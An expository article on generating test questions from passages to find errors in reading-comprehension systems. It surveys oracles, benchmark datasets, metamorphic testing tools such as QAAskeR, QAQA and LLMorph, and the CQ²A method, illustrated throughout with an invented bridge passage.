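# Generating test questions from passages to find failures in reading-comprehension systems

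## Reading-comprehension systems and the parts of a test

A reading-comprehension system is a program that takes a passage of text and a question, and returns an answer. Such systems are useful when the answer has to come from a particular document, as it often does in medicine and law. To find a system's mistakes, testers usually ask it questions they already know the answers to. People used to write these questions by hand, but software-testing researchers now generate many of them automatically. One family of methods starts from the passage. These methods pick out a fact, write a question to which that fact is the answer, and check whether the system gets it right.

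An invented passage might read, "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931. Ada Lindqvist designed it after a flood destroyed the ferry landing in 1928. The city closed the bridge to lorries in 1964." A system given this passage and the question "Who designed the bridge?" should answer "Ada Lindqvist". Without the passage it could only guess, since neither the bridge nor the designer exists.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation*, call this arrangement closed-world question answering: the user supplies both the question and the text, and the software answers from that text alone. In open-world question answering, the user supplies only the question, and the software draws on knowledge it already holds. A large language model is open-world in this sense when it answers from knowledge stored in its parameters during training.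 Software that searches for documents and then reads them combines the two, so its answer can be wrong because the search found the wrong page, even if it read that page well.

Skill at one of these tasks is a poor guide to skill at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen language models separately on each. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on questions from memory but 36.2% when its responses had to be based on a supplied document, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7% and 69.9%. A difference in difficulty between the tests could explain a gap between one model's two scores, but not why o3 scored higher than Gemini on the first test and lower on the second.

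A passage can also contradict what a model has learned, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls context-memory conflict. If a passage says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, then 1899 is the right answer in a reading-comprehension test, even though the tower actually opened in 1889. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that every model it examined did worse when the required answer contradicted what the model had learned, except on tasks that needed no knowledge and mostly involved copying from the passage. Users don't always want a model to follow the passage, however. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave models the same question and text under two instructions, one to answer strictly from the text and one to treat it as possibly misleading, and the correct answer changed with the instruction. Reading-comprehension tests assume the strict instruction. They also work best on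 obscure subjects, because a model may correctly answer a question about the Eiffel Tower from memory, without using the passage.

### Test cases and failures

A test case for language software, as *AEON* (2022) defines it, is a text together with a label, the label being the output that the software ought to produce. For a reading-comprehension system the text has two parts, so a test case consists of a passage, a question and an expected answer. The passage that supplies the material for the question is the seed passage, and the system whose mistakes the tester is looking for is the system under test. Here are two test cases on the Marrow Bridge passage, with answers that a system might give:

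| Question | Expected answer | System's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Marrow Bridge? | Ada Lindqvist | Ada Lindqvist | Passed |
| In what year did a flood destroy the ferry landing? | 1928 | 1931 | Failed |

The wrong answer in the second row is typical. It is a year that appears in the passage, so a system that only looked for something of the right type could easily choose it.

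A failure is a test case on which the system's answer is wrong, judged by the passage. A testing tool produces a list of reported failures, some of which may not be real. If the tester had mistakenly recorded 1931 as the year of the flood, a system that correctly answered "1928" would appear on the list. When human checkers reject such an entry, it counts as a false alarm. Papers in this field usually call every reported failure a bug. The word suggests a faulty line of code that someone could find and fix, but in a neural network a thousand wrong answers may share one cause, or have none that anyone can identify.

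### The oracle problem

A test needs a way to decide which answers are right. Software testers call any procedure that does this an oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. An oracle is easy to write for a program that is supposed to square its input, because it only has to accept the output *o* for input *i* when *o* = *i*². No such formula can check an answer to the question of who designed a bridge. Testers of ordinary software often watch for crashes, but that doesn't help here, because a system can answer "1931" instead of "1928" without crashing.

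In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues observe that researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, while the checking of outputs lagged behind and was mostly left to people. They also define two properties of an oracle. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour *a*, and let *G*(*a*) mean that *a* is correct. The oracle is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), and complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*). An unsound oracle accepts some wrong answers, so the tester misses failures, while an incomplete one rejects some right answers, so the tester gets false alarms. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete. Question answering makes this harder to achieve because a question can have several acceptable answers, as "Lindqvist", "Ada Lindqvist" and "the engineer Ada Lindqvist"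 may all be.

A language model can cheaply write thousands of questions about any passage, but human answers are expensive. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced the SQuAD 2.0 dataset in *Know What You Don't Know*. To measure human accuracy, they paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour, asked them to spend a minute on each question, and collected an average of 4.8 answers per question. That works out to about 84 cents per question, or about $17,000 for the roughly 20,700 questions in the development and test portions, not including the cost of writing the questions.

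An expected answer can come from three places. A person can read the passage and write the answer down, as was done for the standard datasets. The tester can instead compare the system's answers to related questions. For example, "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" and "Who was the designer of the Marrow Bridge?" should get the same answer. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* as a condition that the outputs for several related inputs must satisfy if the system is correct. The tester doesn't need to know that the correct answer is Lindqvist, but a system that wrongly replies "the city" both times passes. Finally, the tester can take a fact from the passage, such as 1964, and then write a question that it answers, such as "In what year did the city close the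 Marrow Bridge to lorries?" Liu and colleagues' method, CQ²A, works this way. This supplies an expected answer without an annotator, provided that the question actually asks for that answer, and much of the work in such a method goes into making sure that it does.

### BoolQ, SQuAD2 and NarrativeQA

Most of the experiments on generated tests draw their passages, and often their original questions too, from the same three datasets.

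BoolQ consists of yes/no questions. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted questions from people who did not already know the answer, so they took anonymised Google queries that began with a word such as "did" or "is" and kept those with a Wikipedia page among the first five results. An annotator judged whether the question was clear before seeing the page, then searched the page for a passage that answered it and marked the answer as yes or no. This procedure, which *BoolQ* describes as "quite expensive", yielded 13,000 questions, and another 3,000 from an earlier dataset brought the total to 16,000. One of them is "Have the San Jose Sharks won a Stanley Cup?" The passage mentions that the team reached the finals once and lost, so the expected answer is no. Such small inferences are common in BoolQ. In the paper's analysis, fewer than 40% of the questions could be answered just by recognising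 a paraphrase.

Because BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, a system can be right by luck. About 62% of the answers in the training portion are "yes", so a program that always said yes would score about 62% there without reading anything. The labels are also imperfect. When three of the authors carefully relabelled 110 examples, the original annotation matched theirs 90% of the time; five of the mismatches were clear errors and six were debatable. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports that annotators reviewed a set of BoolQ questions and marked 13% of them as unanswerable from the passage. One was "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", paired with a passage that never mentions Australia. Even a system that read perfectly would therefore have a fair number of its answers marked wrong when tested against BoolQ's human labels.

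SQuAD 2.0, usually shortened to SQuAD2, has answerable and unanswerable questions. The answerable ones come from the first version of the dataset, and their answers are spans, or stretches of text copied from a Wikipedia paragraph. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) reprints an example: "At what speed did the turbine operate?" The paragraph describes Nikola Tesla's demonstration of a "16,000 rpm bladeless turbine", and the expected answer is "16,000 rpm". Without the paragraph, a reader could not tell which turbine the question is about.

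Rajpurkar and colleagues supplemented these with 53,775 questions that have no answer in the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote each question while looking at the paragraph. The question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" should decline to answer, because the paragraph never names the treaty, but the name of the Act is a tempting wrong answer. For the Marrow Bridge passage, a similar question would be "Who designed the ferry landing?", with Ada Lindqvist as the tempting wrong answer. About half of all the wrong answers that systems gave to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting ones. These labels also contain some noise, since 7 of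 100 sampled "unanswerable" questions did have an answer. A method that starts from a fact in the passage will not produce tests of this kind, because it is designed to write questions whose answers are in the text.

To build NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, matched 1,567 books and film scripts with plot summaries from Wikipedia (their tables add up to 1,572). Annotators then wrote questions and answers from the summaries alone. They had to use their own words, and the website blocked copying. The answers are free-form but short, averaging under five words, and 44% of them still occur word for word in the summary. For the film *Ghostbusters II*, one question is "How is Oscar related to Dana?", with the answer "her son"; in the summary, Dana "has had a son, Oscar". The dataset supports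 an easier task, answering from a summary of about 650 words, and a much harder one, answering from the full story of around 60,000 words.

| Dataset | Form of answer | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes or no | 9,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| SQuAD2 | span of the paragraph, or no answer | 130,319 | 11,873 | 8,862 |
| NarrativeQA | free-form | 32,747 | 3,461 | 10,557 |

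The figures in the table are numbers of questions, and those for BoolQ are rounded. Later papers do not always use these names. Liu and colleagues list the development portions of the original SQuAD2 and NarrativeQA datasets, with 11,873 and 3,461 questions, as test sets.

### UnifiedQA-v2

Three forms of answer would once have required three systems, but UnifiedQA handles them all by treating everything as text. Its input is the question, a separator and the passage, and its output is a string of words, such as "no", "16,000 rpm" or "her son". The input doesn't specify which form to use, so the model has to infer it from the question. Khashabi and colleagues started from T5, a general text-to-text language model, and trained it further on eight question-answering datasets. *UnifiedQA-v2* (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, 2022) raised the number to twenty, including all three datasets described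 above.

UnifiedQA-v2 comes in five sizes, and Liu and colleagues test the middle one, called "large". On each dataset's usual measure, out of 100, it scores 85.8 on BoolQ, 86.3 on SQuAD2 and 63.2 on NarrativeQA, but it had trained on other questions from the same datasets. On a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, which was not part of its training, it gets 38.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The model's developers wondered whether their gains reflected better understanding of language or "mere memorizing of common questions", and testing it on new questions can help to answer that.

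UnifiedQA was no longer one of the most advanced question-answering models in 2025, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way, and UnifiedQA-v2 is far weaker than the language models of 2026. Researchers keep using the family largely because earlier researchers did. *Improving QA System Testing Efficiency Through White-Box Test Prioritization* (Shao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a T5-large UnifiedQA model so that its results can be compared directly with earlier work. That is a sound reason when the aim is to compare testing methods, since every method is then tried on the same model. But a method that finds thousands of failures in UnifiedQA-v2 may find very few in a current model.

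## Making new tests from questions that already exist

Testers often already have questions, perhaps from a benchmark such as SQuAD2 or from a log of user questions that has no correct answers recorded. They can alter one of these questions, run the system on both versions, and check whether the two answers are consistent. Liu and colleagues designed CQ²A to improve on methods of this kind, which they describe as the state of the art.

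### Metamorphic relations

A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 still knows that sin(1.3) = sin(π − 1.3). If a program gives clearly different values for the two, it contains a mistake. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing software this way in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026). *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) found applications of the method to language dating back to 2018.

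Cho and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as an implication. Let *f* be the system under test and let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be two or more inputs to it. The relation then has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

Here *R*ᵢ, the input relation, is a condition on the inputs, and *R*ₒ, the output relation, is a condition on the system's answers. In reading comprehension, each input is a passage and a question. *R*ᵢ might be "the passages are identical and the questions are paraphrases of each other", and *R*ₒ might be "the answers mean the same". The tester takes an existing input, the source, and transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies *R*ᵢ. If the system's answers to the two inputs do not satisfy *R*ₒ, the relation is violated and the tester reports a failure.

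Under most of the relations that researchers use on language, the answer should stay the same, but under some it should change. For example, "Did the Marrow Bridge open before 1940?" and "Did the Marrow Bridge open after 1940?" should get different answers, so a system that answers yes to both is wrong about one of them.

A violation is evidence of a mistake only if the input relation holds, and nothing guarantees this for sentences as arithmetic does for sines. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier papers, and their online list, MT4NLP's *Metamorphic Relations Catalog For Testing NLP Systems*, assigns 14 of them to question answering with a supplied text. Under one of these, the answer should stay the same when the order of the sentences in the passage is reversed. The Marrow Bridge passage would then begin, "The city closed the bridge to lorries in 1964. Ada Lindqvist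 designed it after a flood destroyed the ferry landing in 1928." The name "Marrow Bridge" would appear only in the last sentence, and a careful reader could no longer be sure that it was the bridge Lindqvist designed. A system could reasonably change its answer, and the test would wrongly report a failure.

### Asking about the system's own answer

Chen, Jin and Xie introduced QAAskeR in *Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively* (2021). They reasoned that a correct answer implies a fact, and that the system's answers to other questions about that fact should agree with it.

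Suppose the system answers "Ada Lindqvist" to the question "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" As Zhu (2022) explains in a slide presentation of the paper, QAAskeR first analyses the question's grammar and combines the question and answer into a statement: "Ada Lindqvist designed the Marrow Bridge." It can turn this into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front or adding a form of "do". To make a question that begins with a word like "who" or "what", it chooses a noun or adjective phrase from the statement, other than the original answer, as the new expected answer. If it chooses "the Marrow Bridge", the language model UniLM might write "What did Ada Lindqvist design?"

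Because UniLM sometimes generates a bad question, QAAskeR turns the new question and its expected answer back into a statement. It keeps the question only if this statement's word overlap with the original statement scores above 0.7 out of 1. The system then answers the new question, and QAAskeR checks whether the reply contains the expected answer. To do this, it ignores common words such as "the", finds the closest match for each remaining word, and averages the similarity scores. It reports a violation if the average is below 0.6. In Zhu's example, "the president of Egypt" and "egyptian president" score 1 for "president" and 0.7443 for "Egypt" and "egyptian". The average is about 0.87, so the two phrases count as a match.

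QAAskeR has three relations, which differ in the types of question they start and end with. Its 2023 extension, QAAskeR+, has five, because it adds two that bring in a further fact. Applied to the Marrow Bridge passage, they might give these tests:

| Relation | Original question and system's answer | New question | Answer that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wh-question to wh-question | Who designed the Marrow Bridge? Ada Lindqvist | What did Ada Lindqvist design? | the Marrow Bridge |
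| Wh-question to yes/no question | Who designed the Marrow Bridge? Ada Lindqvist | Did Ada Lindqvist design the Marrow Bridge? | yes |
| Yes/no question to wh-question | Did a flood destroy the ferry landing? Yes | What did a flood destroy? | the ferry landing |
| Wh-question and further fact to wh-question (QAAskeR+) | Who designed the Marrow Bridge? Ada Lindqvist (further fact: it opened in 1931) | What did Ada Lindqvist design that opened in 1931? | the Marrow Bridge |
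| Wh-question and further fact to yes/no question (QAAskeR+) | Who designed the Marrow Bridge? Ada Lindqvist (further fact: it opened in 1931) | Did Ada Lindqvist design a bridge that opened in 1931? | yes |

The relation that starts from a yes/no question originally worked poorly when the answer was "no". If a system correctly answered no to "Did the city close the bridge to lorries in 1931?", the relation would produce the statement that the city did not close it in 1931. Almost any year would then be a correct answer to a question about that statement, such as "In what year did the city not close the bridge to lorries?" Chen, Jin and Xie changed the relation in February 2023, according to their *Artifact for the Paper*, the code repository for QAAskeR. It now generates the question "In what year did the city close the bridge to lorries?" and checks that the reply does not contain 1931.

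A violation shows that two answers disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose the system says that "the city" designed the Marrow Bridge. QAAskeR turns this into the statement "The city designed the Marrow Bridge" and generates the question "What did the city design?" The passage mentions nothing that the city designed, so a good system would decline to answer. That response is correct, but it violates the relation because the first answer was wrong. QAAskeR would report the same kind of violation if the first answer were right and the second wrong, and only someone who read the passage could tell which answer was wrong. Two wrong answers can also agree, so a system that answered "the Marrow Bridge" to the second question would pass.

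For this reason, the people who inspected QAAskeR's results on UnifiedQA counted a violation as valid if at least one of the two answers was wrong. Zhu reports that about 80% of the violations they checked were valid. The relations that changed the type of question produced more violations than the one that turned one wh-question into another. The suggested explanation is that UnifiedQA had learned to associate each dataset with particular types of question. BoolQ, for instance, contains only yes/no questions, so a "what" question about a BoolQ passage would be unfamiliar. In a small manual trial on Google Search, 5 of 20 questions led to a violation.

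QAAskeR depends on short answers because it has to fit them into a statement. *Logical Reasoning Testing of Intelligent Question Answering System* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often reply in full sentences. Asked how certain costs are shared, an older system might say "by everyone", while a chatbot repeats the whole question in its answer. When Shen, Li and colleagues ran QAAskeR on ChatGPT with 3,270 BoolQ questions, it reported only 19 failures. Long answers can't block QAAskeR completely, though, since it reported 2,506 failures for ChatGPT on SQuAD2.

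QAAskeR checks whether answers agree, but some answers also follow from others. If a system gives 1928 as the year of the flood and 1931 as the year the bridge opened, it should also answer that the flood came first. *Knowledge Graph Driven Inference Testing for Question Answering Software* (2024) describes KGIT, a method that tests such inferences. KGIT takes facts from YAGO4, a large public knowledge graph (a database of relation triples), and uses them to build passages and questions with logically connected answers. Its developers generated more than 2.8 million test cases and found inference mistakes in all three models they tried. KGIT needs no existing questions, but because it also makes its own passages, it reveals little about how well a system reads the documents a particular tester cares about.

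### Adding text that should not change the answer

QAQA, by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022), keeps the wording of the original question and passage and adds redundant information that should not change the answer. It shortens the original question to its essentials, then searches a dataset, normally the system's training data, for the sentence closest in meaning to the test input and inserts it. A sentence about bridges fits the Marrow Bridge passage better than one about tennis, and is also more likely to mislead a system that relies on the wrong words.

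Suppose the training data contains a sentence about another fictional bridge, "The Corran Bridge replaced a ferry in 1954." QAQA could ask, "I heard that the Corran Bridge replaced a ferry in 1954. Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" The answer should still be Ada Lindqvist. QAQA can also insert the sentence in the passage, or in both the question and the passage, which gives three relations. The other two relations join the questions and passages of two test cases. In one, the system should answer both questions, such as who designed the Marrow Bridge and when the Corran Bridge replaced the ferry. In the other, it should answer only the first question.

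For free-form answers, QAQA needs a way to decide whether "Lindqvist" and "the engineer Ada Lindqvist" mean the same. It scores their semantic similarity and reports a failure if the score falls below a default threshold of 0.76. Shen, Li and colleagues reused this threshold in their own method, QALT. A common way to get such a score is to have a language model represent each text as a list of numbers, or vector, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

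similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The 0.76 threshold applies only to the answers, not to the choice of sentence to insert. With a higher threshold, QAQA would report more failures, including more false alarms in which the system had only phrased its answer differently. Studies have produced different estimates of how many of QAQA's reported failures are real.

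QAQA's search is a problem for testers of large language models, whose developers rarely publish the training data. QALT instead uses a language model, GPT-Neo, to write the sentence to insert. Given the phrase "the Marrow Bridge", GPT-Neo might write that the Marrow Bridge is the oldest crossing on the river. QALT then uses the description in place of the name: "It is acknowledged that the Marrow Bridge is the oldest crossing on the river. Who designed the oldest crossing on the river?" To answer, the system has to connect the description with the name. QALT's three relations make this change in the question, in the passage, or in both.

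Changing the question caused more reported failures than changing the passage. In Shen, Li and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT failed 28.0% of the tests with an altered question, 16.5% of those with an altered passage and 30.6% of those with both. ChatGLM, another chatbot, had similar rates. These figures overstate the number of real mistakes because the researchers had switched off a filter that removes sentences whose grammar the substitution has damaged. In a separate check of 300 failures reported without the filter, people judged a third to be false alarms. With the filter on, the share was about 13%. Many of the remaining false alarms came from GPT-Neo giving the wrong meaning for a phrase. For example, in a question about the instruments that "the Yuan" brought to China, GPT-Neo described the Chinese currency instead of the dynasty.

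One question can have thousands of altered versions, and testers may not have time to run them all. *QATest* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing which to run as a search problem. It uses fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program large numbers of random or unexpected inputs, and guides the process with two measurements. N-gram coverage tracks which short word sequences the tests have already included, so that QATest can look for new ones. For example, "Who designed the Marrow Bridge?" contains the two-word sequences "who designed", "designed the", "the Marrow" and "Marrow Bridge", and replacing "designed" with "planned" adds two more. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and QATest uses it to prioritize questions. The framework works for systems that read a passage, search the web or query a database.

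### How three language models did on 36 relations

Cho and colleagues used their tool, LLMorph, to run the broadest experiment on language models. They implemented 36 of the 191 relations they had collected. Each test compared a model's answers to an original and an altered input. Ordinary code makes simple changes, such as adding spaces, while a language model, Hermes 2, makes harder ones, such as paraphrases. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, including SQuAD2, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 itself.

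In a test described in *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. The prompt instructed the model to use only this text and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o correctly wrote "unknown", but it answered "cirque" after LLMorph added random spaces to the input. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the sentence doesn't state this, so the second answer was a failure of reading comprehension. LLMorph did not need the correct answer to detect the failure.

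On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. Rates varied more between relations than between models. Adding a random sentence led to violations in 11% of tests, paraphrasing in 17% and simulated typing errors in 21%. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest was for a task that involved naming the relationship between two entities, where swapping the entities should have reversed the relationship.

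Question answering on SQuAD2 had the lowest rate of the four tasks, with violations in 12% of 205,179 tests. Since SQuAD2 comes with human answers, Cho and colleagues could also compare each model's original answer with the dataset's label:

| | Original answer matched the label | Original answer did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 67% | 21% |
| Relation violated | 9% | 3% |

According to SQuAD2's labels, 24% of the original answers were wrong, but the relations flagged only about one in eight of these (3 percentage points of the 24). Models tended to repeat their mistakes when the wording changed, so their answers before and after the change still agreed. The 24% may be too high because the models had to reply in a short sentence, while SQuAD2's labels are short phrases, and an automatic similarity score decided whether the two matched.

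Cho and colleagues emphasise the 9% of tests in which the original answer was right but the relation was violated. The figure is about 11% across all four tasks, and they conclude that metamorphic testing finds failures that labelled testing misses. But the comparison is uneven because they used the labels to judge only the original answers. When a relation expects the answer to stay the same, the original label also applies to the altered question, so a tester with labels could have run the altered questions and caught the same failures. So when labels exist, the benefit comes from having new questions to run, and comparing the two answers adds little, though it may be the only practical check when there are no labels.

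Some of the violations were also false alarms. The researchers inspected a sample of 937 (the paper gives 967 in one place) and judged about 62% to be real failures. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation so that the relations with the most violations would not dominate. The 62% is therefore an average over relations, and the share of real failures among all the violations could be higher or lower. The proportion of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

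Faulty alterations caused the most false alarms. In one case a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not have recognised either. Other false alarms came from the way LLMorph compares answers. It treats two answers as the same if their similarity is at least 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because it failed to match "unknown" with another way of declining to answer. Terragni notes that earlier metamorphic tests of language software had comparable rates of false alarms, so the problem does not seem specific to large language models.

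A language model can also give different answers to the same input. To see how much this mattered, Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violated tests until each had run ten times. 28% were violated every time, and 62% were violated in more than half of the runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems fair for an average over half a million tests, but 38% of the rerun tests were violated in at most five of the ten runs, so a developer investigating a particular failure should run the test several times first.

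Researchers have since tried to make the alterations more reliable. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an altered text only if a language model judges that the original and altered texts imply each other. Checking only that the original implies the altered text would miss lost information. For example, "The Marrow Bridge opened in 1931" implies "The Marrow Bridge opened", but the shorter sentence no longer answers a question about the year. The filter would reject the shorter sentence because it does not imply the original.

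Newer experiments also suggest that false information causes more trouble than untidy text. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) reports tests of systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2% across five datasets. Typing errors and formatting changes had little effect, but adding statements that contradicted the facts raised the rate to as much as 27.6% on one dataset.

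### When existing questions are enough

Altering existing questions makes sense when the tester has no reliable way to extract facts from the passages. A program that extracts facts may do badly on legal contracts or on a language with few software tools, and each fact it gets wrong becomes a wrong expected answer. Metamorphic relations avoid this problem because they need no expected answer from the passage. They also suit questions whose answers are explanations, which are hard to reduce to a name or date. Questions from a real log are ones that people actually asked, but altering them can make them unnatural. Liu and colleagues object that metamorphic methods often produce questions that nobody would ask, and "Who designed the oldest crossing on the river?" with its preamble about what "is acknowledged" is a fair example.

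A tester may also want to measure stability. If a system answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when a word is misspelled, that defect matters to its users, and a single question written from the passage would not reveal it. Terragni recommends that developers start with five to ten relations suited to their product, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and watch whether the failure rate rises. False alarms do less harm here because many will recur from one version to the next, leaving the trend visible.

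But the existing questions limit what the tests can cover. If the only question about the Marrow Bridge passage is who designed the bridge, then every paraphrase, misspelling, or version with an inserted sentence is still about the designer. QAAskeR can generate a question about what Lindqvist designed, but it builds its statement from the original question and answer, so the new question tests the same fact. QAAskeR+ can add another fact only if one is available to it. The system could wrongly date the flood to 1964 and the bridge's closure to lorries to 1928, and still satisfy every relation. To find those mistakes, a tester has to get the two dates from the passage and ask about them.

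## Extracting expected answers from the passage

A tester who picks the expected answer from the passage before writing a question for it needs no annotator, but must make sure that the question asks for that answer. Checking this is easier than finding an unknown answer, because a program can answer the question and compare its result with the expected answer.

Researchers who generate questions for tutoring software and training data were working in this order well before testers were. Li, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Question Generation With to the Point Context*, define the task as finding the most probable question *Q*\* for a given answer:

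*Q*\* = arg max *P*(*Q* | *S*, *A*, *M*)

Here *A* is the answer, *S* is the sentence that contains it, and *M* is a relation extracted from that sentence. In the experiments, *A* came from SQuAD, where crowdworkers had already marked it. A tester who starts from a passage without marked answers needs a program to find *A* as well.

CQ²A, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2025, is such a program. It has four stages:

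1. It extracts entities and relations from the passage to serve as expected answers.
2. A language model reads the passage and writes several questions for each expected answer.
3. Filters remove questions that break set rules, or that the language model itself answers differently.
4. The system under test answers the remaining questions, and CQ²A compares its answers with the expected ones.

The later stages depend heavily on the first, since a false extraction that the filters miss can cause false alarms.

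### Entities

Liu and colleagues use "entity" for nouns, verbs, noun phrases and verb phrases, so "a flood" and "opened in 1931" are both entities. In most language software, the word means something with a name, such as a person or a city, and it often also covers dates and sums of money.

To find these, CQ²A runs Stanza, a language toolkit from Stanford University, on one sentence at a time. Stanza first tags each word with its part of speech, such as noun, verb, pronoun or numeral. It then parses the sentence, working out how the words fit together. For example, it identifies "Ada Lindqvist" as the subject of "designed" and "the ferry landing" as a single phrase.

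Hand-written rules then filter the candidates. A phrase must have at least two words. CQ²A cuts out any clause within a phrase and drops duplicate phrases. Single nouns can't be pronouns. Single verbs must be lexical, meaning that they have content of their own (such as "designed", but not "is"), and they can't be infinitives or modify another word. CQ²A also drops any single word that already belongs to a phrase from the same sentence.

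The published rules leave open how long a verb phrase may be. If it consists of the verb and everything that depends on it, they give these results for the Marrow Bridge passage:

| Candidate | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the Marrow Bridge; Ada Lindqvist; a flood; the ferry landing; the city; the bridge | Kept | Noun phrases of two or more words |
| opened in 1931 | Kept | Verb phrase |
| destroyed the ferry landing in 1928 | Kept | Verb phrase |
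| closed the bridge to lorries in 1964 | Kept | Verb phrase |
| designed it after a flood destroyed the ferry landing in 1928 | Cut to "designed it" | Contains a clause |
| it | Rejected | Pronoun |
| lorries | Rejected | Single word inside a phrase already kept |
| 1931; 1928; 1964 | Not extracted alone | Numerals |

Some of these results are poor. "Designed it" survives because this stage rejects a pronoun only when it stands alone. "The bridge" and "the Marrow Bridge" refer to the same bridge, but both survive because their wording differs, so CQ²A may test the same fact twice.

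A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues do not include numerals among their answer types, so 1931 can be extracted only as part of "opened in 1931". The natural question is "When did the Marrow Bridge open?", and its answer is the year alone. Their program may handle numbers in a way the paper doesn't describe, but a tester who followed the published rules could easily fail to notice that a system confuses 1928 with 1964. Testers who care about dates, prices or drug doses should add numerals to the list. They could also run a named-entity recogniser, a program that labels names, dates and amounts, which would find the three years but not "a flood".

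Stanza also makes mistakes. Stanford NLP's *Model Performance* reports that it gave the right part of speech to 96.2% of words in EWT and 97.6% in GUM, two collections of English text. It did less well at linking each word to the word it depends on and naming the relationship, scoring 86.8% on EWT and 88.2% on GUM, or about one error for every eight words.

A single wrong link in the parse can produce a false answer. In the second sentence of the Marrow Bridge passage, "in 1928" belongs with "destroyed", but a parser might attach it to "designed". CQ²A would then cut out the clause about the flood and leave "designed it in 1928", although the passage gives no date for the design.

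### Relations

The other source of expected answers is relation triples, such as [flood, destroyed, ferry landing]. The relation is the answer, so the question has to mention both the flood and the ferry landing, and the system under test has to supply "destroyed".

Liu and colleagues considered existing extraction tools too limited for this, so they used a language model, GPT-4o mini. They prompt it to extract as many triples as possible, explain them, and replace any pronoun with the noun it stands for. The two entities in a triple must differ, and the relation should be a content verb or a noun, not a linking verb such as "is". The model may also infer relations that the text only implies.

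CQ²A then checks each triple. Both entities must appear in the passage and in the model's explanation, and both must be nouns or noun phrases. The relation must be a lexical verb. This last rule is stricter than the prompt, which also allows nouns, so the model can follow its instructions and still have a triple thrown out. Here is what the rules do to some triples that a model might propose for the Marrow Bridge passage:

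| Proposed triple | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [Ada Lindqvist, designed, the Marrow Bridge] | Kept | The model has replaced "it" |
| [a flood, destroyed, the ferry landing] | Kept | Meets every rule |
| [the city, closed, the bridge] | Kept | Meets every rule, but omits "to lorries" |
| [the Marrow Bridge, replaced, the ferry landing] | Kept | Meets every rule, but the passage does not state it |
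| [Ada Lindqvist, designed, it] | Rejected | "It" is a pronoun |
| [Ada Lindqvist, designer, the Marrow Bridge] | Rejected | The relation is a noun |
| [the council, closed, the bridge] | Rejected | "The council" is not in the passage |
| [the Marrow Bridge, opened, 1931] | Rejected | 1931 is a numeral |

The triple about the city suggests that nobody could cross the bridge after 1964. This may do little harm, because the model that writes the question is also given the passage and can restore the missing detail about lorries. The claim that the bridge replaced the landing is a bigger problem. It is a reasonable guess, but the city might have rebuilt the landing and kept the ferry running. The rules accept the claim because they check each part of a triple separately and do not check whether the passage supports the whole.

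De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, handle implied facts more cautiously. Their program extracts implied facts separately from stated ones, then has the language model challenge each implied fact and discard or correct it. After three rejections, the program abandons that triple. CQ²A doesn't challenge its triples this way and relies on later checks of the finished questions.

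Because it requires a lexical verb, CQ²A would also reject any triple built on "is", the only verb in many sentences in company reports. *CONTEXT-NER* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Deferred revenue for 2020 is $20 billion." The entity extractor might still keep the figure by picking up "$20 billion" as a phrase.

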